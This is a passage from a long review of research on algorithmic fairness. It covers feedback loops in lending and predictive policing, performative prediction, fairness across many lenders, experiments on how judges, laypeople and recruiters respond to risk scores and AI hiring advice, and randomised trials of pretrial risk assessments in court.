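They also tried the model on a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with black applicants as 18% of the population. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a good loan, equal approval rates lowered the average score of black applicants. When a default cost ten times that profit, the bank lent so cautiously that the rule did not lower their average. Equal opportunity, an alternative rule that requires equal approval rates only among people who would repay, did not lower any group's average in either case. But neither rule is safer in general. The researchers show that equal opportunity can even make a bank lend to fewer members of the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule.

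Both rules are less likely to do harm if credit scores understate how reliably the disadvantaged group repays. In that case, the bank is lending less to that group than would be most profitable, so a rule can increase lending by more before it does harm. Anyone who thinks credit scores are biased in this way has a reason to give the warning less weight.

I would put more weight on the shape of the curve than on where it turns, because the 75-point gain for repaying and the 150-point loss for defaulting are assumptions. If a default lowered a score by only 75 points, a loan would raise the expected score of anyone with a better than even chance of repaying. The model also covers a single round of lending and treats a credit score as a measure of how well someone is doing. Liu and colleagues suggest skipping the fairness metric and choosing the cutoff that raises the group's average score the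 most, within a limit on lost profit. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) proves that the institution loses little in the long run under a class of policies that put score improvement first. Both proposals require knowing how loans change scores.

### Patrols that produce their own records

A police department that sends officers where its records show the most crime will collect more records from those places. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this feedback loop with an urn of red and black balls, which represent the department's crime records. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. Each day someone draws a ball at random, sends the officer to A if it is red or to B if it is black, and puts it back. If the officer comes across a crime there, someone adds another ball of the same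 colour, which makes later patrols more likely to go to that neighbourhood.

The model assumes that the officer has no prejudice and discovers crime at exactly the true rate. Suppose that rate is 10% of visits in A and 11% in B, so that patrols in proportion to crime would be split about 48 to 52. If the urn starts half red and half black, B receives 52.4% of the new balls on average, which raises its share of the urn and therefore its share of patrols. When B holds 60% of the balls, it receives 62.3% of the new ones, and when it holds 90%, it receives 90.8%. B's share of new records is always a little above its share of old records, so its share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the officer goes only to B.

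If the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the long-run split is random and depends on the starting balls and early luck. The department never learns that the rates are equal.

The starting records can be very lopsided. For one test, Ensign and colleagues used data on drug crime in Oakland, California, from an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. Two areas had 609 and 7 recorded incidents, although their estimated drug offences per day were 3.69 and 2.36, respectively. Patrols allocated in proportion to those estimates would go to the first area 61% of the time. In the urn model, they ended up going there 100% of the time.

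Real departments also receive reports from residents, which come in wherever the officers happen to be. Ensign and colleagues stress that such reports weaken the loop without removing it. Their formula also shows how much they weaken it. If reports and discoveries have equal weight and the crime rates are 10% and 11%, B's long-run share of patrols is 53.6%, against 52.4% of the crime. With rates of 10% and 20%, it is 73.2% against 66.7%. These are distortions, but nothing like the runaway result. (PredPol, a commercial patrol-planning program, seemed more fragile: in their simulations its predictions still went astray with a large number of reports in the data.)

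The proposed correction is to discard some of the crimes that officers discover, with the chance of discarding each one equal to the share of patrols that went to its neighbourhood. Suppose an officer spends 90 days out of 100 in neighbourhood A and 10 in B, and both have a 10% crime rate. The officer will discover about nine crimes in A and one in B. The department would then discard 90% of the discoveries in A and 10% of those in B, leaving about 0.9 of a crime from each. Crimes reported by residents don't need this correction. A department can correct the data it feeds into a program without changing the program, and in simulation PredPol's predictions then stayed around the correct split, though with a lot of noise.

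The correction accounts for how often officers visit each area, but not for what they do there. If they make arrests for drug possession in B but ignore it in A, the corrected records will still show more crime in B. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction may fail when discovery rates don't match true crime rates.

### The Los Angeles trial

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, looked for racial bias in a real deployment of the algorithm behind PredPol, which two of them had helped to develop. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received a daily map with twenty target boxes, each 500 feet square. Each day, a random draw decided whether they got the algorithm's map or a crime analyst's, and they didn't know which.

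The racial mix of arrests was about the same on both kinds of day. Chance alone would produce differences at least as large as those observed about 70% of the time (p = 0.70). Total arrests in each division were unchanged or slightly lower on algorithm days, but arrests inside the target boxes roughly doubled. The researchers attributed the increase to the algorithm picking places with more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same for both kinds of map in two divisions and lower with the algorithm in the third (8.5% against 14.9%).

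This is decent evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more racially skewed than the analysts' maps did, over periods of five to eight months. It doesn't refute the urn model, because the trial left out most of what drives the loop. The algorithm's inputs were burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which police mostly learn about when a victim calls them. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a department uses arrests or discretionary offences instead.

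The design would also have made a feedback loop hard to detect. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random within the same division, so a crime that an officer discovered on an algorithm day went into records that the analyst could use the next morning, and any gradual drift would have affected both maps. The analyst's map may itself have been biased, and two equally skewed maps would have produced the same null result. The researchers say that they cannot tell whether arrests in general were biased, and that they lacked the data to rule out changes in stops and searches.

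Hot-spot policing, in which a department sends officers to areas with many past crimes, deserves the same scrutiny as predictive software. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols from Baltimore's crime records to compare the two. Both developed feedback bias. The predictive programs were fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but their bias grew faster, so a longer run might reverse the ranking. In some versions the excess patrols went to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac had found in Oakland. A city that replaces its software with hot-spot policing could therefore still have feedback bias, and the Oakland results can't show which neighbourhoods would be over-patrolled elsewhere.

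### Predictions that make themselves true

In both lending and policing, a model changes the data on which its owner will later judge it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) stated this in general form in *Performative Prediction*. If θ is a model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once an institution uses that model. In ordinary machine learning, D is the same for every θ, but here it depends on θ.

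An institution that notices its data shifting will usually retrain. It deploys a model, collects new data, fits a new model and repeats. A stable point is a model at which this stops, because retraining returns the same model. In symbols, θ* is stable if

θ* minimises Risk(θ, D(θ*)) over all θ,

where Risk is the average prediction error. The model is the best available for the data that it has itself brought about. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, since the data there never contradict the model.

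Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a biased coin, an example that *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) sets out in full. The arithmetic is easier to follow in terms of lending. Suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay if offered equal terms. The lender charges more to people it expects to default, which makes repayment harder. For every three percentage points that the lender's predicted repayment rate for a group is above or below 50%, the group's actual rate rises or falls by one point.

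The lender starts with accurate repayment predictions of 60% for A and 40% for B. After it sets its prices, 63.3% of A and 36.7% of B repay. When it retrains on those figures, the repayment rates become 64.4% and 35.6%, and they eventually settle at 65% and 35%. The predictions are then exactly right for both groups, so an auditor who checks calibration will find nothing wrong, and retraining will change nothing. But the lender's prices have widened the gap between the groups from 20 points to 30.

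The stable model is also not the most accurate one. Of all models of this form, the one with the lowest error after its predictions have affected repayment predicts 80% for A and 20% for B. The actual rates move to 70% and 30%, and the average squared error falls from 0.2275 to 0.22. The predictions are now wrong by 10 percentage points for both groups, but repayment is easier to predict because the rates are further from 50%. A lender that cared only about accuracy would therefore choose the model that makes the groups more unequal.

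The urn model has a stable point of the same kind. Once all the patrols go to B, all the discoveries come from B, and the records support continuing to send them there. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a method that reaches stable points with exponentially fewer deployments than earlier methods, and works even if small changes to a model cause sudden jumps in the data. The method is useful to an institution that wants to stop retraining, but the definition of stability contains no comparison between groups.

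A fair result can also be unstable. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models college selection over the long term and finds that equal selection rates do not last, even when neither group has any advantage, because chance keeps reopening the gap. If one group gets a very small advantage through its social networks, the gap can become permanent. An audit that finds parity in one year would therefore be weak evidence of parity in the next.

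### When the fairer policy wins later

The strongest recent model, in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), combines Liu and colleagues' lending model with performative prediction and reaches a more hopeful result. A lender chooses from a menu of policies, each with a fairness weight between 0, where only the lender's losses count, and 1, where only fairness counts. On today's data, improving any of these policies on one measure makes it worse on the other. The researchers then let each policy change its applicants' scores, as in Liu and colleagues' model, and compare the policies again on the applicants who return.

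Some of the compromises turn out to be bad for everyone, because an applicant at the lender's break-even point can become profitable later. Suppose the lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, so that it breaks even on someone with a five-in-six chance of repaying. Lending to that person costs nothing on average today. If she repays and her chance of repaying rises to 90%, her next loan is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 to the lender. If she defaults, the lender turns her down next time and loses nothing further. A lender that rejects her at the outset avoids the risk but gives up the chance of that later profit. Lending slightly below the break-even point is therefore profitable once the second round is counted, and a fairness rule also requires it.

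This argument works when fairness means reducing the rejection rate of whichever group has the higher one. On credit data from the same Federal Reserve report that Liu and colleagues used, and with their score changes of +75 for repayment and −150 for default, a fairer policy beat every policy with a fairness weight below about 0.19. At that weight, the cutoff for black applicants dropped from about 655 to about 580, while the cutoff for white applicants stayed the same. When repayment raised scores by 150 points, the weight was 0.27. If fairness means closing the gap between the groups' rejection rates, the lender can also do so by rejecting more white applicants. The white cutoff then rose from about 600 to 700, and because white applicants were the large majority, the lender's later losses were lowest with no weight on fairness.

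Accuracy is again misleading in an extreme version of the model, where scores can only fall, and only after a default. A lender that judges itself by accuracy appears to benefit from approving more black applicants, even though their chances of repaying get worse. This is because accuracy counts rejecting someone who would have repaid as a mistake, and once more people have defaulted and their scores have dropped, more of the rejections are correct. A lender that counts only its gains and losses on the loans it makes sees no such benefit.

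The comparison behind the hopeful result covers only the second round, so a lender with thin reserves might still object to the fairer policy's cost in the first. That cost is tiny when the cutoff is just below the break-even point, but it may not be when a cutoff falls by 75 points. Fairness here is also measured only by rejection rates, so a policy can count as fairer while lending to people with less than a two-thirds chance of repaying, whose scores are expected to fall under Liu and colleagues' formula. Valdrighi and colleagues show that a small enough step below the break-even point avoids this. They also note that the law may forbid separate cutoffs for different groups.

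### Fair lenders in an unfair market

All of these models have one decision-maker, but a person rejected by one bank can apply to another. *Systemic Fairness* (Ray, Padmanabhan and Bouayad, 2023) distinguishes fairness at a single firm from fairness across the whole market, which depends on whether a creditworthy person gets a loan from at least one lender.

Every lender in a market can satisfy a fairness metric while creditworthy people in one group remain less likely to get a loan offer. Suppose there are twenty lenders, and each independently approves 30% of the creditworthy applicants in each of two groups, so each would pass an audit for equal opportunity. Members of group A apply to all twenty, and 99.9% of the creditworthy ones get at least one offer. Members of group B apply to only three, perhaps because each application takes time or lowers their credit score by a few points, and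 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%, of the creditworthy ones get an offer, which leaves a gap of 34 percentage points between the groups.

Two lenders that each fail a fairness audit can also be fair in combination. If one approves 60% of group A's creditworthy applicants and 40% of group B's, and the other does the reverse, a creditworthy applicant who applies to both has a 76% chance of an offer, whichever group they belong to. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) showed more generally, in *Fairness Under Composition*, that fair classifiers do not necessarily combine into a fair system, and that classifiers that look unfair can form a fair system if they are combined carefully.

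Ray and colleagues explored this in a simulation of 1,000 people, half of them in a protected group that started with a lower chance of repaying. Over fifty rounds, a borrower's chance of repaying rose by five percentage points after each repaid loan and fell by five after each default. Adding a second lender usually narrowed the gap between the groups, because people whom one lender had misjudged got another chance. In a larger version with twenty lenders, the gap was small when everyone applied to every lender. It widened when the protected group applied to three lenders at random, and narrowed again when those three came from the more lenient half.

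One of their results is that better software can make the problem worse. When lenders approved only people with an estimated 80% chance of repaying, more accurate estimates for both groups lowered the approval rate of creditworthy applicants and widened the gap between the groups. Less accurate lenders had mistakenly approved some good borrowers from just below the cutoff.

A second lender helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If all the lenders used the same model (an example of algorithmic monoculture), a rejected applicant would gain nothing by applying elsewhere. The simulation also mostly treats an approval as a success, which the outcome curve gives reason to doubt. Ray and colleagues did test one version in which lenient lenders charged more and so caused more defaults, and some of the improvement disappeared.

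### Real inputs and assumed feedback

Several of these models use real records, but only for the starting position.

| Model | Real data | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Credit scores and default rates from 2003 | How much a loan changes a score |
| Ensign and colleagues | Oakland incident records, estimates of drug use | Where patrols go and what they discover |
| Semsar and colleagues | Baltimore crime records | Where patrols go and what they discover |
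| Valdrighi and colleagues | Credit data from the same source as Liu and colleagues | Score changes, including a 50-point drop after a rejection |
| Ray and colleagues | None | Everything |

None of these researchers compared a model's forecast with what later happened to a real bank's applicants or a real city's neighbourhoods. Brantingham and colleagues measured real outcomes in the Los Angeles trial, but they did not design it to test a feedback model. So the models show that these effects are possible, but not how large they are.

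Part of the lending model would be fairly easy to test. The CCC report recommends comparing people just above a cutoff with people just below it, who are otherwise much alike. A bank with a cutoff of 620 could take applicants who scored 625 and applicants who scored 615, and compare their credit scores two years later. The difference would estimate how a loan affects a score, in place of the assumed 75 and 150.

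The estimate would apply only to people near 620. Whether an equal-approval rule does harm depends on applicants well below the cutoff, and the bank doesn't know whether they would have repaid, because it never lent to them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this problem, in which an institution sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. A lender could get the missing data by approving a few low-scoring applicants at random, at some cost to itself and possibly to them. Few people would want a court to release defendants at random for the same purpose, although New York's near-random assignment of judges gave the bail researchers some of the same information.

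## Experiments on people who receive algorithmic advice or are judged by it

The lending and policing models rely on assumptions about how people respond to a score. Researchers can observe those responses in a randomised experiment by showing the score to some decision-makers and withholding it from others. They can also study the people being scored, by telling some applicants that software will assess them and others that a person will, then comparing what the applicants do.

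### Laypeople predicting new arrests

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to estimate how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested again before trial. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants from a pool of 500. Courts had released all 500, so the researchers knew the outcomes. They paid participants up to $2 extra for accuracy. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw a risk score, which Green and Chen had built to resemble the ones courts use and had checked for calibration.

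The score made participants more accurate. When predictions above 50% are counted as "high risk", the score cut their false positive rate from 17.7% to 14.8%. But the score's own rate was 10.1%, so they would have done better by copying it. They were also poor judges of when to trust it. Their ratings of its accuracy and fairness were not significantly related to how it had performed on the defendants they saw, and the more confident participants tended to do worse.

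Green and Chen measured how far the score moved people by comparing three numbers for each defendant: the average prediction without the score (c), the average prediction with it (t) and the score itself (r). The score's influence is

(t − c)/(r − c).

A score's influence measures how far it moves people's estimates toward it. If people who haven't seen a score of 50% estimate 40% on average, and people who have seen it estimate 46%, its influence is 0.6. When the score was lower than people's own estimates, its influence was about 0.6 for both black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants' predictions were higher than the score 30.0% of the time for black defendants, compared with 22.0% for white defendants.

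This resembles the uneven overrides that made Tool 1 backfire in the worked example, but the effect was small. A score above people's own estimates raised their predictions by an average of 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. The difference was not statistically significant when Green and Chen compared defendants' averages (p = 0.076). It was significant when they counted every prediction separately (p = 0.003), but that method treats repeated judgments of one defendant as independent and can overstate the evidence.

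Participants who saw the score also had lower false positive rates for both black and white defendants than unaided participants did. For each group, the reduction was about 39% of the difference between the unaided rate and the score's own rate. The gap between the groups remained large, with false positive rates of 18.3% for black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants among participants who saw the score.

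Part of the unequal treatment came from double counting. Participants tended to go above the score for people with more prior arrests and convictions, although the score already accounted for these, and black defendants had more of both on average. Once Green and Chen controlled for such details, race was not significantly associated with going above the score, although it still affected how strongly a high score influenced participants.

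A more accurate prediction can also come with a change in how people use it. Green and Chen (2020) tested this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, giving 2,140 laypeople scenarios about either pretrial release or government home-improvement loans. They divided each decision into an estimate of risk and a choice about what to do at that level of risk. For example, a judge who thinks a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court still has to weigh that against the harm of jail. Supporters of risk scores usually assume that a score improves the estimate without changing how people make the choice.

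In the experiment, seeing a risk score changed both participants' predictions of risk and how they weighed risk in their decisions. In the pretrial scenario, participants who saw a score reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan scenario, they became more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which reduced aid by 8.3%. Selbst and colleagues had worried that a judge given a number for dangerousness would neglect goals that nobody had quantified, and the loan result is a mild version of that. An audit of the score's accuracy would have missed this effect, because the predictions did improve.

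### Judges sentencing richer and poorer defendants

For *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), Skeem, Scurich and Monahan recruited 340 judges with sentencing experience. Each judge read one of four randomly assigned versions of a drug case and chose probation, jail or prison. In two versions the defendant was relatively poor, a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school. In the other two he was a computer technician with a degree. One of the two versions for each defendant included risk assessment information. The table gives the probability of jail or prison. Its figures come from Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, which quotes the article at length.

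| | Poorer defendant | Richer defendant | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% | −13.7 |
| With risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% | +16.8 |

The risk information was the same for both defendants, so a local fairness metric would not have flagged it. Yet it reversed which defendant the judges treated more harshly. The gap was about 14 points before and 17 after, so its size alone would have suggested very little change.

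Skeem and colleagues suggest that poverty can make a defendant seem less to blame for the past crime but more likely to commit another. Judges without risk information may have been thinking mostly about blame, and the assessment may have directed their attention to future crime. Green and Chen's distinction between estimate and choice applies here too. The judges may have read the same score as a higher risk when the defendant was poor, or they may have given risk more weight in the sentence. An experiment that records only sentences can't distinguish between these explanations.

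The evidence that a reversal occurred is stronger than the evidence for its size. With about 85 judges per version, the 30-point swing has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, by a rough calculation. The researchers also chose a case in which judges had a lot of discretion and the defendant's risk was moderate to high. They expect weaker effects in real courtrooms, where judges have fuller files and meet the people involved.

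### Choosing CVs beside a biased model

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people reviewing job applications correct a biased recommendation. The 528 online participants had four minutes to read five CVs for a job and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with equally good CVs. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants first chose without help, then did three more rounds with recommendations they believed came from an AI system.

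The researchers had written the recommendations themselves so that they could control the bias. To set a realistic "moderate" level, they had three language models rank similar CVs. For high-status jobs, the models favoured white candidates about 74% of the time. "Severe" recommendations backed candidates from only one racial group. They also reversed the direction of each kind of bias.

Anyone who picked three qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other, so the researchers recorded how often white candidates were the majority. If that happens with probability p, each white candidate has a (1 + p)/2 chance of an interview and each non-white candidate a (2 − p)/2 chance. The last column below gives the resulting impact ratios for high-status jobs.

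| Recommendation | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | 0.99 |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 0.98 |
| Moderate, for white candidates | 74% | 75.0% | 0.71 |
| Severe, for white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 0.58 |
| Moderate, for non-white candidates | 26% | 25.0% | 0.71 |
| Severe, for non-white candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0.57 |

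People who had treated the groups equally when deciding on their own reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly, whichever group it favored, and slightly resisted the severe bias. Impact ratios were well below four-fifths at both levels of bias, even though a person made every decision.

This experiment supports evaluating the tool itself. When reviewers follow advice this closely, the tool's selection rates are a good guide to the employer's, and an ordinary audit of the recommendations would have revealed the problem. The same kind of audit would have found nothing in the sentencing experiment, because the judges introduced the difference themselves.

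Participants also had little reason to disagree with the advice. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so the advice was often the only thing separating them, and participants lost nothing by following it. The experiment therefore shows how a recommendation affects a choice between similar candidates. A recruiter who sees a biased model pass over a clearly stronger candidate might react differently. The researchers also had to discard 15% of the rounds because someone had picked the unqualified candidate, so some participants may have been paying little attention.

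People who were sceptical of the advice resisted some biases much better than others. Among those who said the recommendations had not been important to them, severe bias that matched a common stereotype, such as favouring white candidates for high-status jobs, changed decisions by only 4% on average, while severe bias against the stereotype changed them by 49.3%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice a familiar prejudice more easily than an unfamiliar one.

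The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports a possible remedy: bias fell by 13% when participants began with an implicit association test, a sorting exercise meant to reveal unconscious associations. The paper itself describes the 13% only as a trend, and none of the direct comparisons between participants who took the test first and those who took it afterwards was statistically significant.

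### What a short task leaves out

A participant who makes a bad choice in one of these experiments loses, at most, part of a small bonus. A judge who releases someone against a score's advice may have to answer for it if the person commits a crime, and a recruiter has to work with whoever the firm hires. It isn't obvious which way this difference biases the results. Participants may accept advice out of laziness because they have little at stake, but judges and recruiters may accept it so that they can blame it if the decision turns out badly.

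The participants also worked alone. In a court, a defence lawyer can challenge the score, a probation officer may disagree with it, and a supervisor may notice who keeps overriding it. Green and Chen cite fieldwork in which judges often resisted risk assessments because they disliked the idea of being replaced or watched, a worry the Mechanical Turk participants didn't have. Each task took well under an hour, so such an experiment can't show whether people come to ignore a score after a year of using it, or whether defendants and lawyers learn to work around it.

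Real decision-makers also know things that the tool doesn't. In the arrest experiment, participants saw the five facts that the score used plus the defendant's race and gender, so they had almost no private information that could justify an override. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a judge may notice remorse or a gang tattoo, which no dataset records, but may also be distracted by things such as the defendant's demeanour. The experiment was therefore unlikely to find useful overrides. It also used a selected group of defendants, since it left out everyone whom courts had detained.

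Green and Chen reply that experiments with laypeople are still worth doing. Other research has found that judges are prone to many of the same biases, and participants in earlier experiments behaved very similarly to judges using real scores. Experiments can also reveal a problem before a court adopts a tool, while court records reveal it only after the tool has affected many people. These are good reasons to use experiments to find out what might go wrong, but estimating how much does go wrong requires trials with working officials.

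### Applicants who expect a machine

Selbst and colleagues predicted that defendants would learn to answer the COMPAS questionnaire strategically. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) provides experimental evidence of similar behavior among job and college applicants. Across 12 studies with 13,342 participants, people presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they thought an AI system would assess them.

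One of the studies compared how people described themselves when nobody, a human or an AI was assessing them. On a seven-point scale of analytical thinking, the average was 5.42 with no assessment, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI assessor. People adjusted their answers for either assessor, but more than twice as much for the AI.

Other versions had more at stake. The researchers told 1,789 people that their answers would decide whether they joined a paid research pool, and asked them to rank eight attributes, four of them analytical, by how well each described them. Those who expected an algorithm to assess them ranked the analytical attributes higher. In a pilot on the freelancing site Upwork, 278 people applied for work as an event planner. Applicants who expected an AI assessor rated themselves 4.41 out of 7 on average for being analytical, compared with 4.02 among those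 who expected a recruiter. The researchers could not guarantee random assignment in the pilot.

The effect came from a belief about AI, and it disappeared when the researchers asked participants to write down why an algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected. In another study, telling participants that AI would handle the first stages and a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it. An employer can therefore change the answers it gets by announcing that it uses an algorithm, whatever the algorithm rewards.

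To estimate the consequences, Goergen and colleagues imagined an employer that accepts anyone scoring above 6 on the analytical scale. In that case, 27% of participants would get the job only if an AI system assessed them. The researchers chose this cutoff themselves, but other cutoffs gave a similar pattern. Some people would cross any cutoff by chance when answering the same questions twice, so part of the 27% is probably noise.

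These adjustments make hiring less fair to a particular group only if groups adjust by different amounts. The researchers tested many personal characteristics, including personality and attitudes to AI, and only age made a significant difference, with younger people adjusting more. One significant result among so many tests may be due to chance. A bigger concern for an employer is that the assessment now partly measures applicants' guesses about the assessor.

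### Interviews led by software

An AI system can affect hiring without scoring or recommending anyone. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters evaluated every interview and a standardised test, and decided whom to hire. The jobs were entry-level customer service positions in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

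Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) reports from the paper's abstract that AI interviews increased job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number of people still employed after 30 days by 17%. Professional recruiters had forecast no benefit. Job starts and 30-day retention rose by almost the same proportion, so the extra hires seem to have stayed about as reliably as the others. In a 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel describe the AI agents as a way of collecting information. Recruiters still make the decisions, but they base them on an interview conducted by the AI.

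The system also had drawbacks. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that roughly 7% of AI interviews had technical glitches and that recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews. Even so, nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI.

This trial avoids several weaknesses of the short tasks, because the applicants wanted the jobs and the recruiters were doing their usual work. But its main results are averages across all applicants, which could hide different effects on different groups. An auditor would also have trouble applying a local fairness metric to the tool, because it interviews applicants but doesn't accept or reject them, so it has no selection rate. The comparison would have to use the recruiters' decisions.

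### Who applies and who gets picked

An assessment tool can also affect who applies. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, ran two field experiments on recruitment in the technology sector, one on applicants and the other on the people who evaluate them. Marginal Revolution's *Might AI boost gender diversity?* (2023) quotes their main results. The gap between men's and women's rates of completing an application narrowed when AI was part of recruitment. Surveys suggested this was because women expected less bias from AI than from human evaluators.

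In the second experiment, 500 technology workers evaluated applications. The recruitment software company Sapia describes the design in *How AI recruitment reduces gender bias in traditionally male-dominated workplaces*. Evaluators who saw applicants' genders chose more men, while those who didn't chose equal numbers of men and women. A third group saw both the gender and an AI score, and also chose equal numbers. In this sample, showing the score seems to have helped women as much as hiding their gender.

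Algorithmic advice had opposite effects on evaluators in two experiments. Wilson and colleagues' participants were even-handed until biased recommendations led them to discriminate, whereas Avery and colleagues' evaluators favoured men at first but stopped when they were given a score. The experiments differed both in the tool and in how evaluators behaved without advice, and either difference could explain the contrast.

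In Avery and colleagues' experiments, both effects helped women. But a tool could encourage women to apply while making recruiters less likely to choose them. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women start an application. Without AI, 800 men and 600 women finish it, and recruiters shortlist 20% of each group, or 160 men and 120 women. If the employer announces an AI assessment, 750 women finish, and still 800 men. The tool is slightly biased against women, and recruiters follow it, shortlisting 18% of the women and 20% of the men. The number of women on the shortlist rises from 120 to 135, while the number of men stays at 160.

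| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women who finish an application | 600 | 750 |
| Women on the shortlist | 120 | 135 |
| Impact ratio for women, among people who finish | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Impact ratio for women, among people who start | 0.75 | 0.84 |

An auditor who saw only the completed applications would conclude that the tool had made hiring less fair to women, while one who counted everyone who started would conclude the opposite. The selection rate for women would have to fall below 16%, an impact ratio of exactly 0.8 among people who finish, before fewer women reached the shortlist than without AI. Avery and colleagues similarly conclude from their own data that the tool would have to be substantially biased against women before it reduced gender diversity below its level without AI.

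The gain goes only to women who would otherwise have given up on the application. Those who would have finished it anyway see their chances drop from 20% to 18%, and they could reasonably object that the tool discriminates against them.

The gain also depends on what women believe about the tool. If they learn that it gives women lower scores, the number who finish could return to 600 while recruiters still shortlist 18% of them. That would put 108 women on the shortlist, fewer than before the employer adopted the tool.

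## Randomised trials in courts and child protection agencies

To measure how much a score changes real decisions, a court or agency has to choose at random which of its cases come with one. Few have agreed to do this. Those that have include a county court in Wisconsin and at least three American child protection agencies, which respond to reports of suspected child abuse or neglect.

### What a trial of access measures

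Suppose officials can see the score in some cases (T = 1) but not in others (T = 0), and chance alone decides which. Y is any result that matters to the researchers, such as whether the court demands cash bail or whether a child later goes to hospital with an injury. The effect of access is

average Y where T = 1, minus average Y where T = 0.

The two sets of cases are alike on average except that only one has the score, so the cases without it are the baseline. The difference in outcomes between the two sets includes the effects of everything people did in response to the score.

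A randomised trial estimates the effect of introducing one score into one institution, not the quality of the score itself, so another court could get a different result from the same software. An accurate score has no effect on a judge who ignores it or had already reached the same view from the file. A mediocre score could do some good if it prompts a team to read a file twice.

The trial also misses some indirect effects of the scores, because the same officials usually handle cases with and without them. If a judge learns from the scores which facts matter and applies this to every defendant, the comparison cases improve too and the trial understates the benefit. If a year of reading risk scores makes her stricter with everybody, both averages move together and the difference between them stays the same.

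### The Public Safety Assessment in Dane County

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) gives an arrested person one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new crime, and it flags some people as a risk for violent crime. It uses nine factors, mostly criminal history plus age, and leaves out race and gender. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, that ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered each case as it arrived, and court staff gave the judge a PSA printout only if the number was even. The printout showed the scores, a recommendation, and the age and criminal history information behind them. Prosecutors couldn't see the pending numbers, so they couldn't steer a case into either group.

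The trial therefore tested the whole printout. A judge who changed her mind might have been responding to the score, the recommendation or a tidy list of past convictions.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) is the report to the county on the full trial. The analyses of errors and fairness discussed here use 1,891 cases from the trial's first 12 months. Imai and colleagues sorted the judge's decisions by severity, from a signature bond (a written promise to return that costs the arrested person nothing) to small and large cash bonds. The percentages below come from their published counts.

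| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, all cases | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Signature bond, white | 76.6% | 75.0% |
| Signature bond, non-white | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| Signature bond, women | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Signature bond, men | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| Later missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| Later new crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| Later new violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Overall, the printout made almost no difference to the judge's decisions or to what people did afterwards. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and Imai (2024) counted it as a mistake to demand cash from someone who would have returned to court and stayed out of trouble without it, or not to demand it from someone who wouldn't. The recommendations did not significantly change how often the judge made these mistakes, or the differences by race.

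The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations in roughly 70% of cases. This agreement is a poor measure of the tool's influence, because a tool that recommended a signature bond for everyone would have matched this judge's decisions about 75% of the time.

This may be partly because the judge already knew much of what the score summarised. In the cases without a printout, the judge's decisions were still stricter for people with higher scores. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job and family, which the PSA does not consider.

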